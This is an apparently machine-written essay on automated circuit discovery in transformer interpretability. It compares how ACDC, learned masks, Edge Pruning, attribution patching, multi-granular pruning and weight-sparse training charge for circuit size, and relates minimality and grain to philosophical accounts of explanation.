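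Hall's *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth* discusses Strevens's cohesion requirement, which limits abstraction, and raises problems for "causal entailment", his term for a derivation that tracks causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discuss a case in which Billy's stone shatters a bottle that Suzy's stone would otherwise have shattered. The worry is that elimination could drop Billy's throw from the explanation, since the shattering still follows from Suzy's. But the notes agree with Strevens on a point close to cohesion, that a generalisation is an incomplete explanation if it holds for very different underlying reasons and comes with no account of why it holds.

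### Does minimality carry out only the first step?

The parallel with circuits is close. If each head's output is a statement in the model and the network's answer is the effect, then a subset-minimal circuit is what elimination leaves when nothing more can be removed. Elimination is simpler for deductions than for networks because deduction is monotonic. Adding a true premise never makes a valid derivation invalid, so one pass through the premises is always enough. When two stones hit a window together and either alone would have broken it, elimination can end with either stone, and each counts as a difference-maker because it remains in one of the possible results. Wang and colleagues' test accepts both members of a redundant pair for much the same reason.

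So the claim that minimality performs elimination and leaves out abstraction is roughly right, with two corrections that point in opposite directions.

An ordinary knockout is a weaker test than elimination, the first step in Strevens's account. Eliminating the brick's colour from the explanation means leaving it unspecified, which requires that the window would break whatever the colour was. Mean ablation sets a head's output to one particular value, so a head that seems irrelevant under mean ablation might matter if its output were set to a different value. The worst-case standard in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* comes much closer to elimination, because it lets components outside the circuit take any value from a range.

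On the other hand, elimination can do the work of abstraction if the units are right. "The chip is scarlet" is logically equivalent to two statements, "the chip is red" and "if it is red, it is scarlet". Deleting the second leaves "red". The same manoeuvre works on the three heads. Call their contributions $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ and describe them with three new variables:

$$T = h_1 + h_2 + h_3, \qquad D_1 = h_1 - h_2, \qquad D_2 = h_2 - h_3.$$

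$T$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ carry the same information as the three contributions, which can be computed from them. In the example, $T = 3.0$ and both differences are 0.5. Setting either difference to zero while holding the other two variables fixed leaves the logit difference at 3.0. In a graph with these variables as its nodes, the minimality test therefore removes $D_1$ and $D_2$ as idle and keeps only $T$, which is the coarse explanation.

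The same test keeps all three heads in the graph of heads. The test can therefore only remove units from those the analyst supplies, and it produces an abstract explanation only when the analyst has supplied an abstract variable. Finding $T$ is the hard part, because there are infinitely many ways to recombine the outputs of even three heads, and most of them would make every new variable look necessary.

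### Which parts belong to a mechanism

The closest philosophical relative of the minimality test is mutual manipulability, a criterion that Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* proposes for mechanisms in biology and neuroscience. Under this criterion, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part changes the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour changes the part. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus impairs its memory for places, and giving the rat a spatial task changes the activity there.

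A knockout supplies the bottom-up half of this evidence. The top-down half would come from presenting the task and checking that the component responds to it. Wang and colleagues looked at how the attention heads in their circuit behave on the task, including which words the heads attend to, but their minimality test doesn't use these observations.

The extra half of Craver's criterion would catch at least one case that the knockout test misses. The two constant nodes in Niels and Iván's network pass the minimality test, but neither responds to the task, so both fail Craver's criterion without the analyst having to merge them first. Mean ablation also rules out both nodes, since replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing. But Craver's criterion misses some cancelling pairs. The ReLU pairs that make greedy search fail respond to the input, and removing either ReLU in a pair changes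 the output, so both pass.

Critics object that mutual manipulability confuses causation with constitution, because the parts of a mechanism make up its behaviour rather than cause it, while Woodward's interventions are meant for studying causes. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) reject the charge in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. The objection has less force for circuits because the input causes a head's output, which in turn causes the logits, so ordinary causal experiments provide both halves of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* also describes mechanisms as factors that lie causally between an input and an output.

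Like the minimality test, Craver's criterion doesn't help choose the right level of detail, because a head can pass it and so can each of the head's neurons. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues more broadly that the mechanistic approach has yet to work out its standards for what counts as a cause, what counts as a part and which level to choose.

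### Craver and Kaplan on relevant detail

Some critics took mechanists like Craver to hold that an explanation always improves as it gets more detailed. Craver and David Kaplan replied in a 2020 article, *Are More Details Better?*, that only relevant details improve an explanation. On their account, an explanation always addresses a contrast, why one thing happened rather than another, and a detail is relevant if it makes a difference to that contrast. The complete mechanism contains all and only the relevant factors. Leaving some of them out can make a model easier to understand or compute with, but they count these as other virtues, which don't add to what the model explains.

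Their standard is close to the combined requirements of completeness and minimality. On this view, those two requirements are enough, and a circuit of 300 relevant neurons explains at least as much as a circuit of three relevant heads.

However, "relevant" can be read in two ways. The exact shade of the chip is relevant to the pecking when considered by itself, but irrelevant given that the chip is red. If Craver and Kaplan's norm covers only details that still matter once the coarser facts are fixed, it already rules out needlessly fine detail, and circuits that pass the minimality test can violate it. If a detail only has to be relevant when considered by itself, the norm does not rule out describing the chip as scarlet.

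### The case for leaving grain alone

Someone who thinks minimality is a sound norm as it stands can argue that experiments can establish whether a part is relevant, whereas the right level of detail depends on what the reader wants. They can also argue that a more detailed description contains the information in a less detailed one, since a reader can add up the three contributions but can't recover them from the total.

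The behaviour to be explained also includes how the network responds when it is disturbed. If three heads contribute 3.0, 0 and 0 in one network and 1.0 each in another, both networks have a total of 3.0 and give the same answer. Knocking out the first head lowers the total to 0 in the first network but only to 2.0 in the second. A researcher who wants to edit the model or predict how it will fail therefore needs an explanation that includes how the contributions are split. A rule that rewarded coarse units could also hide opposing effects, for example by merging a name mover that contributes +3.0 and a negative head that contributes −2.0 into a single unit that contributes +1.0.

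To support this case, its defenders would have to identify, for a particular circuit, which interventions the extra detail helps to predict, and explain why those interventions belong to the behaviour in question. They would also have to accept that if relevant detail never makes an explanation worse, a list of all the weights that matter is a better explanation than any list of heads. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so that list could be very long. A defender can consistently reply that the long list is the better explanation and the short one is merely more useful, but then the reason to look for small circuits is that they are useful, not that they explain the behaviour better.

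### The case for charging for grain

The other side's best argument draws on Woodward's own tolerance for fine detail. He allows the full spectrum of shades only because it comes with a function specifying which shades make the pigeon peck. A minimality test treats a circuit as a bare set of components, with no statement of which other outputs from those components would have produced the same answer. The circuit is therefore more like "scarlet" than like the full spectrum, and it has the same fault, because it omits the fact that only the total matters. On this argument, a circuit can pass the minimality test and still be disproportionate even by P*, without any appeal to brevity.

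Others would count detail itself against an explanation. For Strevens, detail that doesn't affect whether the behaviour occurs makes the explanation worse. Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, proposes that the best explanations contain little information, because they are abstract, but cite factors that do a lot to make the event stable.

Anyone who argues for choosing the right level of detail needs a limit on merging, since without cohesion or something like it the ideal circuit explanation would be "whatever makes the model write Mary". They also need a measure that can give different scores to two descriptions of the same circuit. Philosophers have begun work on such a measure for causal claims in general. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) discusses how to put numbers on proportionality.

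The third is evidence that the coarse variable exists in the model. For the S-inhibition heads, an experimenter could estimate the combined signal that the four heads send to the name movers, then replace their outputs with others that differ head by head but carry the same combined signal. If the logit difference stays about the same across many sentences, one entry in the circuit can stand for all four heads when explaining why the intact model prefers Mary. If it changes, the combined signal was the wrong coarse variable, and the four heads need separate entries unless someone finds a better variable.

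## How automated circuit search charges for size

Automated circuit search does not start with a guess about which heads belong together, as the test of whether one signal can stand for four heads does. The researcher supplies a graph of the network, and the search looks for a small part of it that still reproduces the behaviour. Every search method therefore needs a rule for how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller circuit, and that rule determines which details it removes.

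### What ACDC charges for an edge

Conmy and colleagues built ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate the pruning that researchers had been doing by hand. The researcher gives it a graph, a set of task inputs, a corrupted version of each input and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then makes one greedy pass over the edges, from the output back to the input. At each edge, it measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises when the edge carries its value from the corrupted input. If the rise is less than $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

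Write $D(H)$ for the average KL divergence between the full model and a circuit $H$. ACDC removes an edge if

$$D(H_{\text{new}}) - D(H) < \tau,$$

where $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same circuit without the edge. This condition holds exactly when the removal lowers the sum $D(H) + \tau|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of edges. So $\tau$ works as a price. An edge costs $\tau$ to keep, and ACDC keeps it only if it saves at least that much divergence. (One greedy pass need not find the circuit with the lowest sum.)

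The comparison is always with the current circuit, not with the full model, so losses accumulate. The divergence starts at zero, and each removal adds its own increase $\Delta_i$. If ACDC removes $R$ edges, the final divergence is

$$D(H_{\text{final}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \Delta_i < R\tau.$$

The threshold limits each step, and the total can come close to $R$ times as much.

Suppose that $\tau = 0.01$ and that fifty edges each contribute 0.009, with effects that add up. ACDC deletes all fifty, because each removal raises the divergence by less than the threshold, and the circuit ends up with a divergence of 0.45. If a single edge had the same total effect, removing it would raise the divergence by 0.45 in one step, so ACDC would keep it. Both decisions are consistent with a penalty of $\tau$ per edge, since keeping fifty edges adds a penalty of 0.50 to avoid a divergence of 0.45, while keeping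 one adds only 0.01. The penalty for keeping the same total effect therefore depends on how many edges it is spread over.

Real effects on the divergence are rarely additive. The divergence is zero for the full model and can't go lower, so near that point it grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's scores. Suppose that fifty equal edges all push the scores the same way and that removing $k$ of them raises the divergence by $0.00018k^2$. Removing all fifty would again raise it by 0.45. The $k$th removal adds $0.00018(2k-1)$, which stays below the threshold of 0.01 up to the 28th. ACDC therefore deletes 28 edges and keeps 22, raising the divergence by about 0.14. Which 22 it keeps depends only on the order of testing.

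Conmy and colleagues' results on the docstring task show how much loss accumulates in practice. Their graph of the small model has 1,377 edges.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Edges kept | Most the loss could be ($R\tau$) | Actual KL divergence | Mean logit difference (full model: 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 5.6 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 128 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The losses are far below the ceiling because most edges do almost nothing. But they are also 66 and 13 times the threshold, so a reader who takes $\tau$ for the circuit's error would be badly misled. The 34-edge circuit on average prefers a wrong variable name to the right one. (So does the 37-edge circuit that Conmy and colleagues reconstructed from the original study, with a mean logit difference of −1.6.)

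### The Greater-Than circuit and the choice of measure

The best-known ACDC result is the 68-edge circuit for the greater-than task. All 68 edges belong to the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues implemented it.

In that run, Conmy and colleagues used a different metric, the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones. They set the threshold at $\tau = 0.01585$, so an edge survived if removing it lowered this difference by at least about 1.6 percentage points.

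A task measure such as logit difference penalises removing an edge only if the circuit gets worse at the task, so a search can accept a removal that makes the circuit better than the full model, however large the change. On the indirect-object task, some searches that optimised logit difference returned circuits with a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model on the same data. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer KL divergence for this reason, since it penalises any departure from the model's output.

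The choice of metric also affects which heads the search can find. With logit difference, ACDC never recovered the negative name movers, whose removal improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. At $\tau = 0.00398$, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges to heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

Redundant parts are hard to find under either measure. In a toy transformer where two heads feed an OR, ACDC removed the first head's edge. This made the second head's edge essential, so ACDC kept it, and the resulting circuit included only one of the two redundant heads.

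The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model before the search begins, and computing time influenced the choices Conmy and colleagues made. For the indirect-object circuit in their main figure, they didn't separate the heads' query, key and value inputs, and the search took eight minutes. For the docstring task, they didn't separate token positions, because the long inputs would have slowed the search. One head in the docstring model does different jobs at two positions, and no setting of $\tau$ could have distinguished those jobs in the graph they used.

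### Learned masks

ACDC decides about one edge at a time. Another group of methods gives every unit a mask, a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent. A unit with mask $m_i$ passes on

$$m_i h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_i)\, h_i^{\text{corrupted}},$$

where the two $h$ terms are its outputs on the real and the corrupted input. A mask of 1 leaves the unit running and a mask of 0 knocks it out. The model's own weights stay fixed. The masks minimise a loss of the form

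$$D(H) + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i \neq 0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty for one unit and the sum is the expected number of units kept.

The difficulty is that a yes-or-no choice has no gradient. If the masks could simply take any value, many would settle at something like 0.3, leaving units half in the circuit. Most of these methods use the hard concrete distribution, which makes each mask random during training. For each unit, the program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

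$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \ln\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2s - 0.1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is a constant. Stretching $s$ to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cutting off the ends makes exact zeros and ones common. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 1$, the mask is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and in between in the rest. The probability that it isn't 0 is a smooth function of $\alpha$, so the penalty has a gradient. After training, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

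Subnetwork Probing, which Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush devised in 2021, puts such masks on a model's components. It was meant to locate linguistic information, so it also trained a small classifier on the model's internal states. Conmy and colleagues removed the classifier, used KL divergence as the measure of fit and replaced masked outputs with corrupted ones instead of zeros. The adapted method adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each component it keeps. Conmy and colleagues reported the result in edges, counting every edge between two surviving components. An early head and a late head add the same penalty during the search, although the early head may add many more edges to the reported size.

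"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares methods by how well each separates the edges in published circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task, 0.85 on greater-than and 0.98 on docstrings, while Subnetwork Probing scored 0.82, 0.81 and 0.94. The ranking changed with the settings, and the published circuits may contain unnecessary edges, so these gaps are weak evidence that either method's way of penalizing size is better.

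Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, puts masks on edges. It has no fixed price. The researcher chooses a target $t$ for the sparsity, the share of edges removed. If the current sparsity is $q$, the loss is the KL divergence plus

$$\lambda_1 (t - q) + \lambda_2 (t - q)^2,$$

and the training procedure raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for as long as the circuit falls short of the target. Removing one edge from a graph of $N$ edges raises $q$ by $1/N$, so at any moment each edge costs about

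$$\frac{\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2(t - q)}{N}.$$

Every edge has the same price, and the price rises until the circuit is small enough.

Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone. They added a mask for each node, which can switch off all of the node's outgoing edges at once. The node masks speed up the search, but the penalty counts only the edge masks.

On a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same KL divergence. It also recovered the exact circuits of two compiled transformers. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.88 million edges. They found circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions that match the full model's performance with about 0.04% of its edges. That is still roughly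 1,500 edges, far more than the 68 in the greater-than circuit.

### Attribution scores

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(\tilde z_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L,$$

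where $z_u$ and $\tilde z_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the real and the corrupted input, $L$ is a task measure such as logit difference, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. In words, the score is the size of the change times the sensitivity of the result to that change. The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute value of the score and keeps the top $n$.

Here the researcher directly sets $n$, the number of edges to keep. An edge stays if fewer than $n$ others outscore it, regardless of its effect on the divergence. Each edge is also scored as if all the others were in place, which ignores how its importance depends on which others are present, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out.

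Gradient-based scores can fail on an OR gate such as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, which is 1 if $x$ or $y$ is 1 and 0 if both are 0. When both inputs are 1, a small change in either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and both edges score 0. They therefore rank the same as edges that have no effect.

A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the real one. As $x$ and $y$ rise together from 0 to 1, the output responds to each of them only during the first half of the path. The average gradient is 0.5, so each edge scores 0.5. EAP-IG can thus keep both members of a redundant pair, whereas ACDC keeps one and plain EAP may keep neither.

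### One edge or fifty

To test how these size penalties respond to a more detailed graph, we can draw a connection with an effect of 0.45 as either one edge or fifty edges with effects of 0.009 each, assuming the effects add.

| Charge | Drawn as one edge | Drawn as fifty edges |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.01$ | Kept | All deleted |
| Learned masks, $\lambda = 0.01$ per edge | Kept, at a cost of 0.01 | All deleted, since keeping them costs 0.50 |
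| Top 100 edges, where 100 other edges score 0.02 | Kept | All deleted |
| Target share of edges, current price 0.01 per edge | Kept | Deleted if only this connection is split, kept if every connection is |

A fixed penalty per unit prunes a finer graph more heavily, because the same contribution incurs the penalty many times. A target share prunes it less heavily. If the researcher splits every edge into fifty, the total $N$ grows fiftyfold and the penalty on each part falls to a fiftieth, or 0.0002, so a part that contributes 0.009 easily exceeds it.

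None of the four penalties rewards merging edges. If removing any one of the fifty edges would raise the divergence by 0.011, ACDC keeps them all, for a total penalty of 0.50. Replacing them with a single edge would reduce the penalty to 0.01 and leave the divergence unchanged, but the search can only keep or delete edges. The penalty on fifty edges can make the search drop a connection that matters, but can't make it describe that connection more simply.

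A researcher could run the search on both graphs and choose the one with the lower sum of divergence and size penalty. This would favour the merged edge, but it would also favour merging everything, because a graph that treats the whole network as one unit has zero divergence and a penalty of only one $\tau$. Comparing graphs this way would therefore require a limit on merging, just as Strevens's abstraction requires cohesion.

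### Separate prices for blocks, heads and neurons

The method in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to penalizing a circuit for how finely it is specified, with a different penalty for each level of detail. It jointly trains hard concrete masks on whole blocks (all the attention heads of a layer, or its feed-forward sublayer), single heads and individual neurons. If a block's mask ends at zero, all the masks inside it go to zero too.

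Haider and colleagues scale the penalty at each level to between 0 and 1, then multiply it by a constant they choose. If the scaling divides by the number of units at that level, each unit in GPT-2 small adds a penalty equal to the constant divided by that number.

| Level | Weight | Units | Price of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention block | 0.2 | 12 | 0.017 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.1 | 12 | 0.008 |
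| Attention head | 3.0 | 144 | 0.021 |
| Neuron in an attention output | 1.5 | 9,216 | 0.00016 |
| Hidden neuron in a feed-forward block | 5.0 | 36,864 | 0.00014 |
| Output neuron in a feed-forward block | 1.5 | 9,216 | 0.00016 |

Coarse units have low weights so that the search doesn't remove large functional parts too readily, and fine units have higher weights to encourage selective pruning. The paper reports that the same weights worked on all three of its tasks without retuning. The weights were chosen because they made the search behave well, and the paper doesn't claim that a head is worth 150 neurons in an explanation.

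These penalties also favour finer descriptions. Keeping a whole feed-forward block adds 0.55 to the penalty, 0.008 for the block and 0.54 for its neurons. In the circuit for the gendered-pronoun task (choosing "he" or "she" to match a name), the first feed-forward block keeps 1,104 of its 3,072 hidden neurons and 669 of its 768 output neurons, which adds about 0.27. Yet the whole block is shorter to describe, since naming it takes one yes-or-no answer, while specifying which 1,104 hidden neurons are kept takes up to about 2,900. A penalty on fine detail would count that longer description against the partial block, but this penalty is lower for the partial block than for the whole one.

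The resulting circuits are small by most counts. The table shows what the search kept in GPT-2 small. The neuron percentages are shares of the neurons in the blocks and heads that the search kept.

| | Indirect object | Gendered pronoun | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads (of 144) | 21 | 37 | 28 |
| Feed-forward blocks (of 12) | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden neurons in surviving feed-forward blocks | 67% | 14% | 30% |
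| Attention neurons in surviving heads | 67% | 72% | 95% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

(For the indirect-object circuit, the main results table in the paper lists 12,300 hidden neurons as active, but the layer-by-layer counts and the reported sparsity show that this is the number removed. The circuit keeps 24,564.)

Haider and colleagues conclude from results like these that many neurons are irrelevant inside components that coarser methods keep. On the tasks they compared, Edge Pruning and EAP kept every feed-forward block whole, while the pronoun circuit omits 86% of the hidden neurons even in the three blocks it retains. If the removed neurons are idle, the finer graph leaves out unnecessary parts that the coarser one had to include.

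But a fixed penalty per neuron can remove neurons that each contribute a little along with idle ones. The search removes a hidden neuron whenever keeping it would lower the divergence by less than about 0.00014, and it removed thousands. The final divergence of 0.49 is large enough that many of them could have made small contributions. The greater-than circuit is much better evidence that the removed parts were idle, because its divergence is only 0.006 after the search removed 70% of the hidden neurons in five blocks and all of seven other blocks.

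Haider and colleagues also compared their circuits with those of the edge-based methods at similar sparsity, after converting nodes to edges.

| Task | Multi-granular pruning | Edge Pruning | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 heads, divergence 0.61 | 41 heads, 0.36 | 116 heads, 2.45 |
| Gendered pronoun | 37 heads, 0.49 | Not run | 106 heads, 0.15 |
| Greater-than | 28 heads, 0.006 | 74 heads, 0.04 | 113 heads, 0.09 |

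Multi-granular pruning's circuits have the fewest heads every time, but on two of the three tasks another method is more faithful. This fits what each method penalizes. Edge Pruning adds no penalty for involving another head as long as the number of edges stays low, while multi-granular pruning penalizes each head but not the connections between them. Its circuits also don't specify which of the surviving parts communicate, as Haider and colleagues acknowledge.

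The indirect-object circuit also contains no attention heads in layers 2 to 9 (counting from 1), where Wang and colleagues found all the induction heads and all the S-inhibition heads. Yet its logit difference is 3.20, almost the same as the model's 3.18, possibly because the corrupted sentences keep the original wording apart from some changed names. The knocked-out heads could then still signal where the repeated name is in the sentence, and the circuit would use that information without those heads counting toward its size.

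### Sparsity imposed in training

All the methods so far analyze a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead limit the number of nonzero weights during training. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

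Limiting the number of weights during training can change how the network does a job, which masks on a finished network can't do. If fifty small weights share a job, most of them are likely to fall below the cutoff, and training can then move the job to one large weight. According to Gao and colleagues, the constraint discourages the model from using more neurons than it needs for a concept. But because training simplifies the network itself, the result is a simple circuit for a new network, not a simpler description of an existing one.

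They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To find a circuit for each task, they again used learned masks, here on the smallest units available, including single neurons and single channels of the residual stream. They set removed units to their average value over the training data. The masks are trained to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each unit kept, and an automatic tuning procedure sets the penalty separately for each model and task. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

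At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicts text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early feed-forward layer detects a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. However, sparser weights made the models worse at predicting text, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

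A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. Single weights in a sparse network may therefore be reasonable units for an explanation, which is doubtful for the 768 individual numbers in an ordinary head's output.

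Even in these networks, pruning left detail that Gao and colleagues removed by merging components. One of their circuits determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. Attention layers 2 and 3 write to the same residual channel, and their outputs rise and fall together. When Gao and colleagues replaced layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's, the model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They concluded that layer 3 only amplifies layer 2's signal, so they dropped it and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They treated a late feed-forward layer in much the same way.

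The final circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward neurons, apparently because merging made them unnecessary. They say their pruning algorithm doesn't merge redundant nodes in this way. They also warn that merging can hide superposition, in which a network represents several concepts with the same units, so they tested each merger first.

### Small circuits and cancelling errors

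A circuit can have a low size penalty and a low task loss without being what the model uses. The main criticism of pruning by learned masks is that it may remove parts that matter individually but cancel one another out. If knocking out unit A lowers the logit difference by 2 and knocking out unit B raises it by 2, ACDC, like other greedy searches, would probably keep both. Learned masks can drop the two together, which reduces the size penalty without increasing the task loss.

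If A and B cancel on every input, dropping both is correct, as with the two constant nodes in Niels and Iván's example. But if they cancel only on the task's inputs, or only because of the values that replace them, a circuit that drops both gets the right answer partly by luck. A search that looks for the best-scoring subset among an enormous number can easily find such circuits. The loss in the weight-sparse work makes them easier to find, because it rewards the right answer without comparing the circuit's output to the model's.

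A replication on small models trained on simple stories suggests that the worry is justified. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but pruning also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it concentrates on the name. Some circuits for a version of the indirect-object task also failed whenever both names had the same gender, although the full model got most of those sentences right. The replication replaced removed units with zeros, which made the circuits smaller than replacing them with averages did, so the problem may be less severe in the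 original work. These results are evidence against the pruning procedure but not against training with sparse weights.

Conmy and colleagues had already checked for something similar by scrambling the weights of a trained network and using each method to search it for a circuit that reproduces the original network's behaviour, which should not exist. Subnetwork Probing made some progress, especially when it replaced outputs with zeros, and they took this as a sign that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that aren't there.

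Gao and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They concede that their circuits fall short of the strictest standard, which requires a circuit to keep working when the removed units are set to any values they take in normal use. But they argue that unusual values matter only if the circuit depends on the removed units, and that such values should hurt performance far more often than help it. When they instead removed only the circuit and left everything else running, performance collapsed.

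The argument about unusual values is sound for a knockout chosen at random, but the masks come from a search for knockouts that help, which should find rare favourable combinations. The reverse test shows that the units in the circuit matter to the model, which rules out a circuit made entirely of irrelevant parts. It can't show that the removed units are irrelevant, or that the remaining ones do the same job in the full model as they do alone.

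One remedy is to knock out only some of the units outside the circuit at a time during training, either a random part or the part whose removal does the most damage, and leave the rest running. A and B would then often be present without each other, so their errors would no longer cancel, and the search would have to include both units despite the size penalty or accept the loss.

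## How the fidelity threshold and the ablation method change circuit size

To search for the smallest faithful circuit, a researcher must first choose a fidelity threshold, which is the largest loss of faithfulness the circuit may have, and an ablation method, which determines what replaces the parts of the network outside the circuit. Either choice can change which circuit is smallest and which components count as necessary.

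### Two families of circuits

Suppose two search methods each produce a family of circuits, from small to large, in a hypothetical network of 100 units.

| Faithfulness required | Units in family A | Units in family B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 40 | 20 |

At an 80% faithfulness threshold, A's circuit is half the size of B's, and at 95% it is twice the size of B's. If faithfulness rises linearly with circuit size between these points, both families need 12 units at 83%. Nothing about the network makes 80% a better threshold than 95%.

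The threshold also determines which units are necessary. Suppose A's 40-unit circuit contains the 5-unit one, and the other 35 units add about 0.43 percentage points each. At a threshold of 95%, removing any one of the 35 makes the circuit unfaithful, so they all pass a test of local minimality. At 80%, all 35 are unnecessary, even though each still adds the same 0.43 points.

### Scoring every size at once

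Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, so that the choice of threshold wouldn't affect the comparison between search methods. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component knocked out. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. To knock out a component, they give it the value it takes on a counterfactual input, a fixed partner for each test input that often has a different right answer.

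Each method supplies circuits at ten maximum sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges (after the conversion of nodes and neurons to edges) up to all of them. Plotting $f$ against the share of edges $k$ gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises with two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues use two scores because earlier studies used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One was to find the components that help the model do the task, and the other was to find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. For example, leaving the negative name movers out of the indirect-object circuit makes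 it better at the task, which raises CPR, but can also make it behave less like the model, which worsens CMD.

The benchmark covers four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The table shows CMD on the indirect-object task for two of the models. The last column shows how well each method separates a known circuit's edges from the rest in a separate model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

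| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Measured effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
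| Learned edge masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Measuring each edge's exact effect did worse than this approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues attribute this partly to using fewer examples, because exact measurement is slow, and partly to scoring each edge as if the others stayed in place.

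The ablation method changes the ranking too. Counterfactual ablation beats mean ablation by a wide margin on GPT-2 small, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation. On the model with a known circuit, however, EAP did slightly better with mean ablation. This is a gap of 0.05 on one small model, but it is a reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has found the right edges.

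### What an average over sizes hides

Averaging over circuit sizes replaces the choice of threshold with a fixed set of weights. With the trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use, circuits with at least 20% of the edges determine about 85% of the score, and circuits with 1% or less determine about 1.4%. The result for random scores fits this weighting, since a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model would get a CMD of 0.75.

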